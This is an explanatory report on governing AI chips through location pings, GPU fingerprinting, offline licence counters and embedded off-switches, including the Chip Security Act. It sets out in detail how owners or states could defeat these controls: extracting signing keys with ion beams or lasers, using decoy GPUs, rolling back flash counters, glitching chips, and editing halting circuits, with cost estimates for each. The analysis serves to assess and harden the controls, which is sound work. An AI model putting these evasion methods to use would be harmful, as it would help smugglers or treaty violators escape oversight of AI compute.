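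On Nvidia's chips, the signing keys belong to a feature called confidential computing, which protects a customer's data and code during processing from a compromised operating system or an untrusted cloud company. The GPU uses the keys to prove to the customer that it is genuine, a process called attestation. Nvidia did not design the feature to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access, according to its August 2025 white paper, cited in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026). Tee and Happel name focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes as tools that might extract the keys.

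That limit is reasonable for the feature's original purpose, because a company that rents out GPUs has little to gain from cutting one open to spy on a customer and could lose its business by doing so. In a location check, however, the owner is the one under suspicion, and the regulator relies on a key inside the owner's GPU.

The chip could sign the challenge in software, firmware or dedicated hardware. According to R Street's account of CSET's analysis, software is the cheapest and least secure option, while hardware is the most secure but cannot be added to chips already in use. CSET recommends firmware as a compromise. Firmware signing would cover more chips sooner than hardware signing, but an attacker who can glitch a GPU into running altered firmware may be able to make it reveal the key without touching the die.

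R Street worries instead that a new network path into the protected part of the chip would endanger the data the feature was built to protect. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the software would be transparent, run separately from customers' computations and use channels that Nvidia already uses for attestation. It adds that the chip's owner would control the software. This control should reassure honest customers, but it also lets a dishonest one switch the software off.

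### CSET's verdict

In September 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published the most thorough assessment so far, CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*. They judged each method by its accuracy, its security, whether a regulator could verify the result, and whether the method could be repeated. Feldgoise told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. Satellite positioning, inventory software, video inspections and inspections by mail fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

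The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost of pings and inspections. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. This result favours pings as long as the signatures come from the right chips. A decoy with a stolen key will pass every ping, but an inspector who looks in the rack will see that the GPU is missing. CSET recommends inspections as a supplement, mainly to follow up leads.

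CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS's earlier *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, which looks too low. R Street gives CSET's range as 39 to 500 landmarks, and Transformer quotes an IAPS estimate of $25,000 a year for each. The landmarks alone would then cost about $1 million to $12.5 million a year, excluding the cost of investigating alerts. Using existing cloud servers, as a demonstration with H100s did, might reduce this. Even the higher figure is far less than the value of the smuggled chips, which is about $20 billion based on Epoch AI's median estimate and a price of $30,000 per H100.

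CSET expects location checks to generate enforcement leads and raise smugglers' costs, but says that serious shortcomings limit their value and have had too little attention. It recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip belongs, even after several resales, and having an independent organisation run the landmarks. These measures address dishonest or careless owners but don't protect the key.

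Pings also cannot show who is using a chip, so a Chinese company that rents GPUs in a Malaysian data centre over the internet will never trigger an alert.

### Recognising a GPU by its behaviour

Tee and Happel propose recognising each GPU by small manufacturing differences instead of the secret key. This resembles a physical unclonable function (PUF), but it needs only software and no special circuit.

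The program makes the GPU's processors race to update a shared counter. An Nvidia H200 contains more than a hundred of these small processors. In each round, one thread on each processor tries to read the counter and increase it by one, and the number it reads shows its place in the queue. The order differs from one GPU to another, and the results of many rounds together form a fingerprint.

The server sends the GPU a seed, a number that determines which threads race and how long each one waits first. A different seed gives a different fingerprint. If each GPU had only one fingerprint, the owner could record it and replay it from a decoy. Before selling a GPU, the manufacturer would run the program with many seeds and store the results. Later, a landmark would send one of those seeds, compare the answer with the stored fingerprint and time the reply.

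Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 H200s rented through a cloud marketplace. They ran it ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. For each GPU and seed, they used eight runs as the stored record and tried to identify the GPU from the other two. The program matched a single run to the right GPU 98.8 percent of the time. When they took the better match of two runs, it was right every time. A second test, with 8 GPUs and 16 seeds, confirmed that different seeds give clearly different fingerprints.

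This is a good result for a first attempt, but 24 GPUs is a small sample. The perfect score is statistically consistent with an error rate of up to 1.5 percent, which would mean 1,500 wrong results per round of checks in a fleet of 100,000. Tee and Happel expect that a larger fleet would need more runs per GPU. They also don't know whether fingerprints stay the same as a GPU ages, changes temperature, is shipped, or restarts. If the fingerprints drift, honest owners will trigger alarms.

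The timing is a bigger problem, because each run takes about 2.9 seconds and the location check depends on milliseconds. Tee and Happel note that an owner might speed up the calculation, for example by overclocking the GPU, and use the time saved to hide the delay from a longer signal path. A 1 percent speedup would save 29 milliseconds, enough to move the GPU 2,900 kilometres farther away over fibre without a late reply. That is more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen.

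Registration also takes time. A daily check over four years uses 1,460 seeds, and running each one eight times would occupy every GPU for more than nine hours before its sale. Weekly checks would reduce this to about 80 minutes. Someone also has to keep the stored fingerprints secret. A state that stole the database could answer for every GPU in it without opening any chips, which would be a class break.

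The method has one advantage over a key against an attacker with a laboratory. Delayering shows the design that all H200s share, but the fingerprint depends on how individual chips differ. The attacker would instead have to predict the outcome of the races, perhaps by running the program with a huge number of seeds and training a model on the results. Nobody knows how hard this is. Tee and Happel call for repeated attempts to break the method, and suggest keeping several fingerprint programs in reserve so that an attacker cannot prepare for all of them.

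### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require location checks by law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move in July to put three chip measures into the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure in it is very likely to become law. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December 2026. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), his was the last approval needed, and the bill's text could appear within days.

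The Chip Security Act would allow alternatives to pings. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), accepts security mechanisms in software, firmware or hardware, as well as physical ones. Periodic audits at the customer's site would count, and the Commerce Department would choose among the options. Exported chips would need some mechanism within a year of the Act becoming law, up from 180 days in the first draft. Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory for about four years. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits, which gives an owner time to prepare.

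Companies would also have to report any chip whose location the mechanism failed to confirm, and any evidence of tampering or spoofing. An operator therefore couldn't avoid suspicion by keeping a chip from responding to pings. But a decoy with a genuine key leaves no evidence of tampering or spoofing in the ping data.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that of course the company could track its chips, though they never put this in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's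 request for confirmation.

Nvidia's conduct has since supported Foster. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the identity and location of chips. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs but gave no start date for the requirement. The tool's signed reports work only on the two latest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and not on the H100 or H200.

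Foster is probably right about whether location checks work with customers who don't tamper with their chips. But neither Foster's account nor the association's objection covers an owner who opens the chip. Voltgrid News relays a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted location.

### Who would pay to extract a key

An ordinary smuggler has little reason to extract a GPU's secret key. Once its GPUs stop responding to location checks, the shell company can disappear, leaving the regulator with a lead to an empty office. The GPUs will run just as well in China, because a location check only reports on a chip and does not control it. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would make advanced GPUs depend on licences.

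Extraction is also harder here than it was on the RP2350. IOActive destroyed that chip to read its antifuses, but a smuggler needs the GPU to survive, since the decoy is meant to let the real chip run elsewhere. The smuggler must therefore use lasers, needles or glitches on a live chip. Because there are no published costs for doing this on a GPU, the table uses the assumptions from the first example in the fleet-cost formula: $50 million for research, $1,000 and ten machine-hours per attempt, 90 percent survival and $30,000 per chip.

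| GPUs moved | Total cost | Per working GPU | Machines busy for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $54 million | $54,400 | 1–2 |
| 10,000 | $94 million | $9,400 | 13 |
| 100,000 | $494 million | $4,900 | 127 |
| 660,000 | $3 billion | $4,500 | 837 |

A smuggling ring that moves 1,000 GPUs would spend more on key extraction than on the GPUs themselves, and almost all of the extraction money would go to research. A state could afford the larger operations. However, the operation in the table's last row, which matches Epoch AI's median estimate, would need more machines and skilled operators than a state could easily gather or hide.

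Stealing the keys may not be worthwhile even for a state that can afford it. A state that buys smuggled GPUs doesn't mind if the regulator guesses where they went, so stolen keys would mainly protect the reseller, who could then go on buying. Investigators have uncovered more than ten smuggling schemes, according to Tavenner's interview, and the trade has continued, which suggests that resellers are easy to replace. Paying $94 million to protect one makes sense only if location checks and inspections make new ones scarce.

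A software flaw that made the firmware reveal its key would be a class break, and even small smugglers would then use decoys.

Extracting the keys is worth far more to a state that has signed a treaty. Suppose it has declared 10,000 GPUs at a known site and wants to run them secretly somewhere else. The breach would be revealed if the GPUs stopped answering pings, so the state needs a decoy for each one, and $9,400 per GPU is a modest price. Pings would not expose the decoys, but a surprise visit could. Inspectors could check a random sample for missing GPUs. Unlike the check for altered dies, which also uses a random sample, this would destroy no chips.

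The state might fill the gaps with dummy hardware. Tee and Happel's fingerprints could be more useful in on-site inspections than in remote checks. An inspector at the rack can disconnect a GPU from the network before sending the seed, so the answer has to come from the machine in front of them, and the 2.9-second response time no longer matters.

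## Offline licences: the counter that must not go backwards

A location check can reveal that a GPU has gone missing, but it does not stop the GPU from working. Offline licensing would, because each chip would run only while it held a current licence, and a regulator that lost track of a GPU could stop issuing licences for it. The chip would not need a permanent connection to the regulator. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests delivering licences over a network or on physical media, so a data centre with no internet connection could still take part.

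How secure the licences have to be depends on their purpose. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes licensing firmware as a supplement to export controls. The firmware would reduce the number of smuggled chips in working order, but is not expected to be perfectly secure. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls for a "pause button" that would let governments halt AI development on chips already in use. Licences would still help export controls if smugglers unlocked a few hundred chips, but a pause would fail if one state unlocked 100,000.

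### A licence measured in clock cycles

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version that existing chips could receive as a firmware update. The licence is a small file that the regulator signs with a private key. It states which chip it is for, the licence number and how many clock cycles the chip may run. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that paces a chip's circuits. The paper's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last a little under seven days at 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100.

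The licence therefore has no expiry date. Petrie chose cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track how long the chip has been running. A date would require a clock that kept time while the chip was switched off, and the owner could try to set that clock back. The owner gains nothing by slowing the chip to make a licence last longer, because the chip also computes more slowly.

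When the chip starts, it first verifies the manufacturer's signature on its firmware. The firmware then looks for a stored licence and checks four things:

1. The device number in the licence matches the chip's own.
2. The licence number is higher than any the chip has used before.
3. The allowance is plausible, for instance not negative.
4. The signature is valid under the regulator's public key, which is stored in the firmware.

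If the licence passes, the chip records the licence's number as used and adds the cycles to its allowance. It subtracts cycles as it runs. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops and checks for another licence. If it finds none, it stays stopped until the owner supplies one.

The chip has to keep the recorded licence number when it loses power, or the owner could restart the chip and load the same licence again every week. It doesn't keep the remaining allowance, so an owner who switches the chip off halfway through a licence loses the rest. This means the chip doesn't need a protected memory that it can constantly rewrite.

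The chip must also protect a second number, the lowest firmware version it will accept. Old firmware contains no licence check, but the manufacturer's signature on it is still valid, so only this minimum keeps the chip from running it. An attacker who lowered the minimum once on a chip would never need a licence for that chip again, whereas lowering the licence counter works only until the next licence runs out.

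Petrie estimated that developers could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six, and that existing chips could have licensing within a year. Two years later, in April 2026, Ansari still rated hardware-enforced licensing as needing research and development, so nobody has tested the estimate. Owners would also have to install the update. Petrie suggests requiring this by law, or making it a condition of warranties and easier export approval. Under his proposal, each chip would produce a signed report to prove that its minimum version had gone up. Neither measure would affect the smuggled GPUs already in China, whose owners have a strong incentive to keep the old firmware.

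### Running at one percent

RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a version in which an unlicensed GPU slows down instead of stopping. According to Ansari, it runs at 1 percent of its normal computing performance. At that rate, the 660,000 smuggled H100s in Epoch AI's median estimate would do the work of 6,600, far fewer than the 100,000 chips a frontier developer may use at once.

RAND's scheme could also meter other quantities. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists several, including running time, energy, arithmetic operations and data sent to memory. When a licence runs out, the chip could slow down everything or just one function, such as memory transfers. Slowing one function is riskier, because the owner can look for computations that make little use of it. Petrie's design has a similar weakness if the chip compares its use with its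 allowance only during operations that the owner can avoid. Petrie would tie the comparison to operations that occur frequently and are hard to disable.

The fallback to 1 percent of full speed gives no extra protection against a laboratory attack, because an attacker who controls the result of the licence check still gets full speed.

RAND compared its scheme to Intel On Demand, under which customers paid to activate functions already built into their server processors. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial Software Defined Silicon initiative* reports that customers could pay once or by use, and that many in the industry objected to paying for features they felt they had already bought. Intel archived the project's software repository in November 2025, apparently ending the project. On Demand is good evidence that a chipmaker can sell processors that need a licence for some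 functions, but poor evidence that the lock would withstand an attack by a state, because few customers would set up a laboratory to avoid Intel's fees.

### What an attacker would have to change

An owner whose licences have run out can attack several parts of the scheme. Some of these attacks would be class breaks, while others need work on each chip.

| Target | What the attacker does | One-time discovery or work on every chip |
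|---|---|---|
| Licence counter | Restores an older value, or stops the chip from recording a new one | Every chip, and again for each licence |
| Clock or meter | Makes the chip count fewer cycles than it runs | Every chip if this takes rewiring; one-time if software can reset the count |
| Regulator's public key | Replaces it with the attacker's own key | Every chip if the key is hardwired; one-time if altered firmware can run |
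| Regulator's private key | Steals it and signs new licences | One-time |
| Firmware check | Makes the chip accept altered or outdated firmware | Every chip if this takes a glitch; one-time if a signed release has a flaw |
| Device number | Gives many chips the number of one licensed chip | Every chip, but one licence then serves them all |
| Halting mechanism | Ties its signal to "run" | Every chip |

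A class break is most likely in the firmware check. A chip accepts any release signed by the manufacturer that is at or above the stored minimum version, so one flawed release is enough to cause one. The manufacturer can repair the flaw and raise the minimum, but an owner who wants to cheat won't install the repair. Petrie concludes that each release needs thorough testing before it ships.

A glitch against the firmware check has to succeed on every chip each time the chip starts. The attacker can make this easier by restarting a chip until the glitch works and then leaving it running for weeks.

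Where the check takes place also matters. According to Nvidia's product brief for a version of the H100, which Petrie quotes, a "CEC device" authenticates the firmware before the GPU may load it. The wording suggests that this device is a separate component on the circuit board, which an attacker could reach without opening the GPU. But RAND's report, as Ansari summarises it, also describes keys and secure boot built into the GPU, so defeating the device on the board might not be enough.

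The public key is a poor target if it is hardwired into the die. An attacker's own 256-bit key would differ from the regulator's in about half its bits, so replacing the regulator's key would take around 128 circuit changes per chip, far more than tying the halting mechanism to "run". Stealing the regulator's private key requires no work on chips. Petrie suggests that a licence could require signatures from several regulators, for instance two thirds of an approved group, so that one theft would not be enough.

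The meter may be easier to attack than the key. The cheapest way to build a meter would be to use the H100's existing counters for arithmetic operations and data transfers. Ansari considers this the weakest option against an adversary, because firmware can access the counters and Nvidia designed them for debugging. Petrie would have the chip compare several readings and cancel the rest of its current licence if they do not match. An honest owner would lose at most one licence to a false alarm, and the regulator could replace it. A cheat would also lose at most one licence and could try again with the next.

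### Laptop counters that went backwards

In November 2026, Werling, Prein and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin published *Hello Again*, the first security study of a widely used kind of protected counter. The paper examines counters that Windows computers use to limit guesses at a PIN.

A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values, but it is safe because the computer records wrong guesses and makes the user wait after too many. In most modern PCs, software inside the main processor keeps this record but stores it in a separate flash chip on the circuit board. Chipmakers generally cannot put rewritable flash memory on the same die as their fastest logic, so the designer of an AI accelerator would face the same choice about where to store a licence counter.

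The processor encrypts and authenticates the record, so an attacker cannot edit it. But an attacker can copy the whole record, guess a few PINs and put the old copy back, as a chip owner might restore an old licence record. Newer flash chips therefore contain a replay-protected monotonic counter. The processor increases this counter as it updates the record, so an old record does not match the counter when the processor next starts. The processor and the flash chip authenticate some of their messages with a shared key.

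Werling and colleagues first tried restoring an old copy on nine computers. Seven detected it, including three Intel machines whose flash chips had no protected counter. Two AMD desktops, which also lacked such a counter, accepted it. Microsoft's Windows 11 hardware requirements include protection against this attack on many AMD platforms, and the researchers think the two desktops arguably fall short.

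They also defeated the protected counters, in two ways. First, they extracted an authentication key from flash chips made by Winbond, which has more than a quarter of the market, by disturbing the chips' power supply. With that key, a device between the flash chip and the processor could report any counter value. Second, AMD's processors never checked whether the counter had increased, so the device could suppress the increase unnoticed, whichever company had made the flash chip.

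The attack was cheap, using a small custom circuit board built around a $5 Raspberry Pi Pico 2 W. The researchers removed the flash chip from the computer's circuit board to connect their device, but they did not open any die. With the device, trying every four-digit PIN on an HP laptop with an AMD processor would take 40 hours instead of the 69 days implied by Microsoft's documented waiting times. On a laptop with an Intel processor and a Winbond flash chip, trying every six-digit PIN for the disk encryption would take 20 days instead of 19 years.

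The protected counters could also return to zero without any fault. In chips from all three manufacturers the researchers tested, a counter at its maximum of about 4.3 billion returned to zero at the next increase. Reaching the maximum took four to six weeks of continuous increases. Macronix, one of the manufacturers, replied that it would take about 680 years at the normal pace. An attacker also needs the counter's key to increase it, so this is a minor flaw, but the industry standard for monotonic counters does not state what should happen at the maximum.

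None of the affected companies had committed to fixing the underlying flaws by publication. Winbond was considering a change to its silicon but gave no date. AMD could probably solve its problem with a firmware update, and the researchers had proposed ways to do so, but AMD had not given them a technical assessment. Microsoft promised only to raise its recommended minimum PIN length from four digits to six. Each extra digit makes a PIN ten times harder to guess, but offline licensing has no equivalent protection, because an attacker who can turn back the counter already holds a valid licence and has nothing to guess.

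Werling and colleagues argue that the industry reintroduced this exposure. Older PCs kept such records in a separate security chip, and attackers could listen in on its connection to the processor. Moving the security functions into the processor removed that exposed connection, but storing the counter in flash created another. They recommend that Intel return to its earlier protection, which they believe relies on a counter kept by the processor's own security system. That protection resisted the simple restore, but they did not try a more elaborate attack.

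Nobody has published a similar test on an AI accelerator. If an accelerator kept its licence counter in external flash, though, its owner might not need the ion beams and microscopes described in earlier sections. If developing the attack cost $1 million, fitting a device to each accelerator cost $200 and 99 percent of the accelerators survived, then by the fleet-cost formula 10,000 working chips would cost about $6 million, or $600 each, compared with $9,400 in the first example of circuit editing. The device would have to stay in the server, where an inspector could find it without opening the GPU's package. That might deter a state secretly cheating on a treaty, but not a buyer of smuggled chips, who wouldn't be inspected.

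### Three places to keep the record

A designer can store the record of used licences in external flash or in antifuses on the die. Alternatively, the designer can keep no lasting record and store only the current allowance in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off.

| Place | What a physical attacker has to do | Burden on an honest owner |
|---|---|---|
| External flash | Restore an old copy or fit a device to the circuit board, with the die untouched | A failed flash chip may disable the accelerator |
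| Antifuses on the die | Stop the chip from writing or reading them correctly, or edit the circuit | Each restart uses up one of a limited number of licences |
| Volatile memory on the die | Make the chip repeat an old request, or alter the allowance while the chip runs | The chip needs a new licence after every power-up |

External flash has room for any number of licences. Pairing each flash chip with one processor through a secret key makes it safer, but also makes repairs harder. When the flash chip on one of the Berlin group's laptops failed, the processor would not accept a replacement, and the manufacturer offered only to replace the whole main board. A data centre could lose a $30,000 accelerator in the same way. If the manufacturer allowed repair shops to pair new flash chips, attackers could try to abuse that procedure.

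#### Antifuses

An antifuse counter uses up one bit for each licence. Daily licences over five years come to 1,825, so Petrie allows about 2,000 bits per counter. That is a small memory, but it has to be on the chip from the start. Petrie guessed in an earlier paper that existing chips might have only tens or hundreds of one-time programmable bits to spare. With 100 bits over five years, each licence would have to last about 18 days, and a diverted chip could run that long after the regulator stopped issuing licences. Restarts make the shortage worse because each one cancels the current licence. A chip that restarted every two weeks would use 130 bits over five years on restarts alone.

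An attacker can't return an antifuse counter to an earlier value, because its bits cannot be unset. IOActive's method of reading antifuses doesn't help either, since the count isn't secret. The weak point is writing to the counter, which needs a high voltage. Petrie notes that an attacker may be able to disable the voltage source. The counter would then stop advancing and the chip would keep accepting the same licence, much as the payphone cards covered with sticky tape kept giving free calls.

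The designer can prevent this by making the chip read the new bit back before it adds to the allowance, a check like the one AMD left out. The licence then doesn't work if the voltage is missing, so the attacker has to make the chip misread its antifuses, as Aedan Cullen did on the original RP2350. On an accelerator, the attacker would need to do this for every licence on every chip. A circuit edit that fixed the counter's output at a low value would last, but would require a laboratory with a focused ion beam (FIB).

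#### Volatile memory

If the allowance is kept in volatile memory, it starts at zero whenever the chip powers up, so there is no old record to restore. The chip generates a random number, and the regulator signs a licence valid only for that number. Petrie suggests this approach for chips without secure permanent memory, and the later design for an embedded off-switch adopts it.

An attacker can reuse an old licence only if the chip repeats an old random number. With 128 random bits this practically never happens, but tampering with the generator could make repeats more likely. If tampering left only 20 bits random, there would be about a million possible numbers. An attacker with 1,000 saved licences would then find a match after about 1,000 restarts on average, or some 17 hours at a minute per restart. The attacker might be able to reduce the randomness this way by interfering with the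 power supply, without opening the package. Petrie therefore suggests combining several sources of randomness.

The attacker could also use a laser to raise the allowance while the chip is running, much as Ledger's researchers set two bits in the RP2350. The right bits would be harder to hit on an accelerator because its circuit features are much smaller, and the attacker would have to repeat the work whenever the allowance ran out or the chip lost power.

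This protection inconveniences honest owners. After a power cut, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would need 100,000 new licences before it could resume work. At a site without an internet connection, someone would have to carry the requests out and the licences back in.

Numbered licences avoid that delay because owners can collect them in advance, but a state could also stockpile them. If it had saved a year's worth before breaking a treaty, the off-switch would take effect a year late. Petrie proposes that regulators demand signed proof that a chip has used its earlier licences before they issue more. A licence tied to a fresh random number is much harder to stockpile, because it is valid for only one request and becomes useless once the chip loses power.

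Keeping the record or the allowance on the die blocks the cheap attack on external flash, so a state would probably need a laboratory. But if the whole chip relies on a single halting mechanism, a state with a laboratory can edit that mechanism and ignore the counter, wherever the designer stored the record.

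## Embedded off-switches: thousands of licence checks on one chip

Petrie's embedded off-switch, a design from September 2025, replaces the single halting mechanism with thousands of independent licence checks spread across the chip. An attacker has to defeat nearly all of them without damaging the surrounding circuits. The design is meant to reverse the usual situation in computer security, where the defender has to succeed every time and the attacker only once.

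Petrie mainly considers attacks by a secret non-state project with a budget of about $1 billion, and treats a state that openly attacks its own chips as the more ambitious case. No working prototype exists yet, according to Ansari.

### How one block works

Petrie calls each licence check a security block. It works like the dead man's switch on a train, which stops the train if the driver lets go. A switch that needed an "off" signal would be useless, because the owner could block the signal by shielding the chip or keeping it off the internet.

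Each block goes through the same cycle:

1. When the chip powers up, the block's usage allowance is zero and the block does not work.
2. The block generates a fresh 128-bit random number, which the owner passes to the authoriser, for example a regulator or a group of governments.
3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and, if it is valid, adds a set amount to its allowance.
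5. Every operation that the block performs lowers the allowance by one. At zero the block stops until it receives another licence.

The random number prevents the owner from replaying old licences. With a sound generator, the chance that a new number matches an old one is about 1 in 10²⁵, even after five years of twice-daily licences for a million chips.

The operations in step 5 are ordinary work that the chip can't do without, which Petrie calls essential logic. A block might add numbers, or send data left or right depending on the first bit of an address. An attacker therefore has to disable the check while keeping the essential logic running, rather than cut out the whole block. Petrie would make that risky by placing the check's transistors right next to those of the essential logic.

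An owner might also try to write software that uses only the parts of the chip without blocks. Petrie proposes auditing the layout to confirm that several blocks control every path for computing or moving data.

The main design has no secret to steal, because checking a signature takes only the public key, which the factory hardwires into every block. The circuits that send out random numbers and bring in licences don't need protection either, because an owner who tampers with them can block licences but can't forge one.

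### Room for ten thousand blocks

The circuit that checks signatures takes up most of each block. Petrie cites a compact version with fewer than 9,000 gates, or about 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The random number generator can take as few as 70 transistors. Together they use most of the budget of 40,000 transistors per block. At that budget, 10,000 blocks would take up half a percent of an H100's transistors.

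Ansari thinks that 40,000 transistors is a tight budget once designers add glitch detectors and protection against side-channel attacks, judging by the size of such defences in smart cards and payment terminals. The main block does need protection against glitches, but it doesn't need side-channel defences, because those protect secrets and everything it handles is public. Even if each block grew tenfold, 10,000 of them would take up 5 percent of an H100, and 1,000 would take up 0.5 percent.

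The objection applies more strongly to the variants Petrie sketches for extra safety, some of which do store secrets. One uses the cipher AES with a secret key in each block. Petrie cites an AES circuit, hardened against side channels, that occupies 20 square micrometres on a 40-nanometre chip. That figure must be a mistake, because the 40-nanometre chip in the Red Team study fitted fewer than 20 standard cells into that area. The variant may still be small enough to be practical, but this figure is not evidence of that.

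The licences also create a lot of traffic. Petrie expects each chip to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, enough for roughly 600 blocks. A chip with 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes, and a cluster of 100,000 such chips would need a billion signatures at every renewal. Computers can handle that load, but the operator of an isolated data centre may be less comfortable with the traffic, because encrypted stolen data would look just like the random numbers.

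Having so many blocks also creates a risk for honest owners. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance per year of wrongly shutting down, about 1 percent of chips with 10,000 blocks would have a false shutdown each year.

### Multiplying the risk of each edit

Suppose that unlocking a chip takes k edits, that each succeeds with probability p, and that one failure ruins the chip. If the edits succeed or fail independently, the share of chips that survive is

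y = pᵏ

| Success rate per edit (p) | 1 edit | 100 edits | 1,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically none |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A laboratory that succeeds at 99 out of 100 edits would have a good chance of disabling a single halting mechanism on a chip. If each chip had 1,000 blocks to edit, the laboratory would have to start with about 230 million chips to end up with 10,000 that work. Akerson's warning that even experts sometimes fail therefore matters much more here than for a single edit.

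The work also takes far longer. At one hour per edit and with no failures, making 1,000 edits on each of 10,000 chips takes 10 million machine-hours, or more than 1,100 focused ion beam (FIB) machines running around the clock for a year. If 99.9 percent of edits succeed, a laboratory that tests each chip as it goes and discards it at the first failure would need about 17 million machine-hours. With the prices and research budget from the first example of the fleet-cost formula, the total comes to about $2.3 billion, or $229,000 per working chip, compared with $9,400 in that example. The total is more than twice the budget of the secret project that Petrie has in mind, though a state could afford it.

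A designer can raise k further without adding blocks. Petrie suggests giving each block several copies of its allowance counter, so that one edit is not enough to defeat the block. If each block needed two edits, and each edit succeeded 99.9 percent of the time, the share of chips surviving the attack would fall from 37 to 14 percent.

The assumption that one failure ruins the chip is shakier. A single defective transistor among 80 billion can make a whole chip fail, according to Nvidia's account of its failure-analysis laboratory, but it doesn't always. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Launches Hopper H100, World's Largest AI And Compute Accelerator* reports that the full design has 144 processing units and that one version of the H100 has only 132 switched on. Spare units let a manufacturer sell chips with some defects, and an attacker might similarly be able to use a chip with some damaged units.

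This could undo most of the protection. Suppose a designer spread 1,000 blocks evenly over 132 processing units, with seven or eight in each. At a 99 percent success rate, about 93 percent of the units, or around 122, would survive. The state would have a chip running 7 percent slower, whereas the simple formula predicts a dead chip 99.996 percent of the time. The state would need a way to switch off the damaged units, and a failure in a shared part such as a memory controller could still kill the chip. A designer should therefore put many of the blocks in those shared parts. If 100 of the 1,000 blocks were there, only 37 percent of chips would survive at the same success rate.

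### Attacks that reach every block at once

The formula also assumes that each edit succeeds or fails independently of the others. Suppose that every edit succeeds on half the chips, perhaps because the laboratory prepared them well, while 2 percent of edits fail on the other half. The average success rate is still 99 percent, but half the chips survive 1,000 edits. A laboratory that learned to recognise the good half early would lose little time on the rest.

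The defender has a more serious problem if an attacker can skip the edits. Blocks that check licences separately may still share wiring. If the licence checks received their timing signal through a separate branch, cutting that branch after one licence had loaded might freeze every allowance above zero. The designer can prevent this by running the essential logic from the same branch, so that cutting it also stops the blocks' work.

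Test circuits are harder to avoid. Manufacturers commonly build in circuits that can load values into registers all over a chip, which they use to find faulty chips before sale. If these circuits reached the allowance counters, anyone who reactivated them could fill every counter at once. Aedan Cullen and Ledger's researchers both turned debugging back on in an RP2350 where it had been permanently disabled. Keeping the blocks out of the test circuits would prevent this attack on the counters, but it would also make it harder for the factory to catch a faulty block before it stopped an honest customer's chip.

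#### Glitches

A voltage glitch can also reach many blocks at once, because they share a power supply. Petrie argues that glitches are unreliable even against one circuit and that an attacker would need to succeed against thousands. But a failed glitch, unlike a failed edit, usually leaves the chip intact, so the attacker can try again. Suppose each glitch has a 1 percent chance of unlocking any given block, and unlocked blocks keep their allowance. After about 900 tries, which might take minutes, only about one block in 10,000 would still be locked.

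To prevent this, a failed attempt has to erase the attacker's earlier progress. Petrie proposes glitch detectors that reset a block's allowance, and random timing that stops one glitch from hitting every block at the right moment. A glitch that crashed the whole chip would also reset every allowance, since they all return to zero at power-up. The RP2350 also had glitch detectors and random delays, and several attackers got past them.

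#### Flaws in the design

If a chip has ten thousand copies of a block, any mistake in the block's design appears in all of them. If software could exploit a flaw in the licence check, the attack would be a class break and would need no laboratory. Petrie therefore recommends putting several different designs on each chip, with different signature algorithms, some of them quantum-resistant. If each of three designs had a 10 percent chance of a serious flaw, and the flaws were unrelated, the chance that all three had one would be 0.1 percent. The real figure would be higher, because engineers who work from the same specification tend to make related mistakes.

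One variant uses no cryptography. The factory stores 10,000 secret bits in each block's antifuses and gives the authoriser a copy. The block's random number selects 50 of the bits, and a valid licence must contain their correct values. Petrie calculates that an owner who had recorded every licence would know half the bits after five years of monthly licences. Guessing the other 25 in a typical request would take 2²⁵ tries, or about a year at one per second.

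That estimate overstates the difficulty if the owner can get a new random number for every guess, because some requests contain far fewer than 25 unknown bits and are much easier to guess. On average the owner would succeed after (4/3)⁵⁰ tries, or about 1.8 million, which takes three weeks. Success would give the owner one month's licence for one block, so this is a weakness in a back-up design but does not defeat the scheme. Reading the bits with an ion beam, as IOActive did on the RP2350, would destroy the chip they were needed for.

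#### Stolen keys and altered designs

A thief with the authoriser's private key could unlock every chip that carries the matching public key. Besides requiring several signatures on each licence, Petrie suggests storing the keys in certified security hardware and using different keys for different batches of chips.

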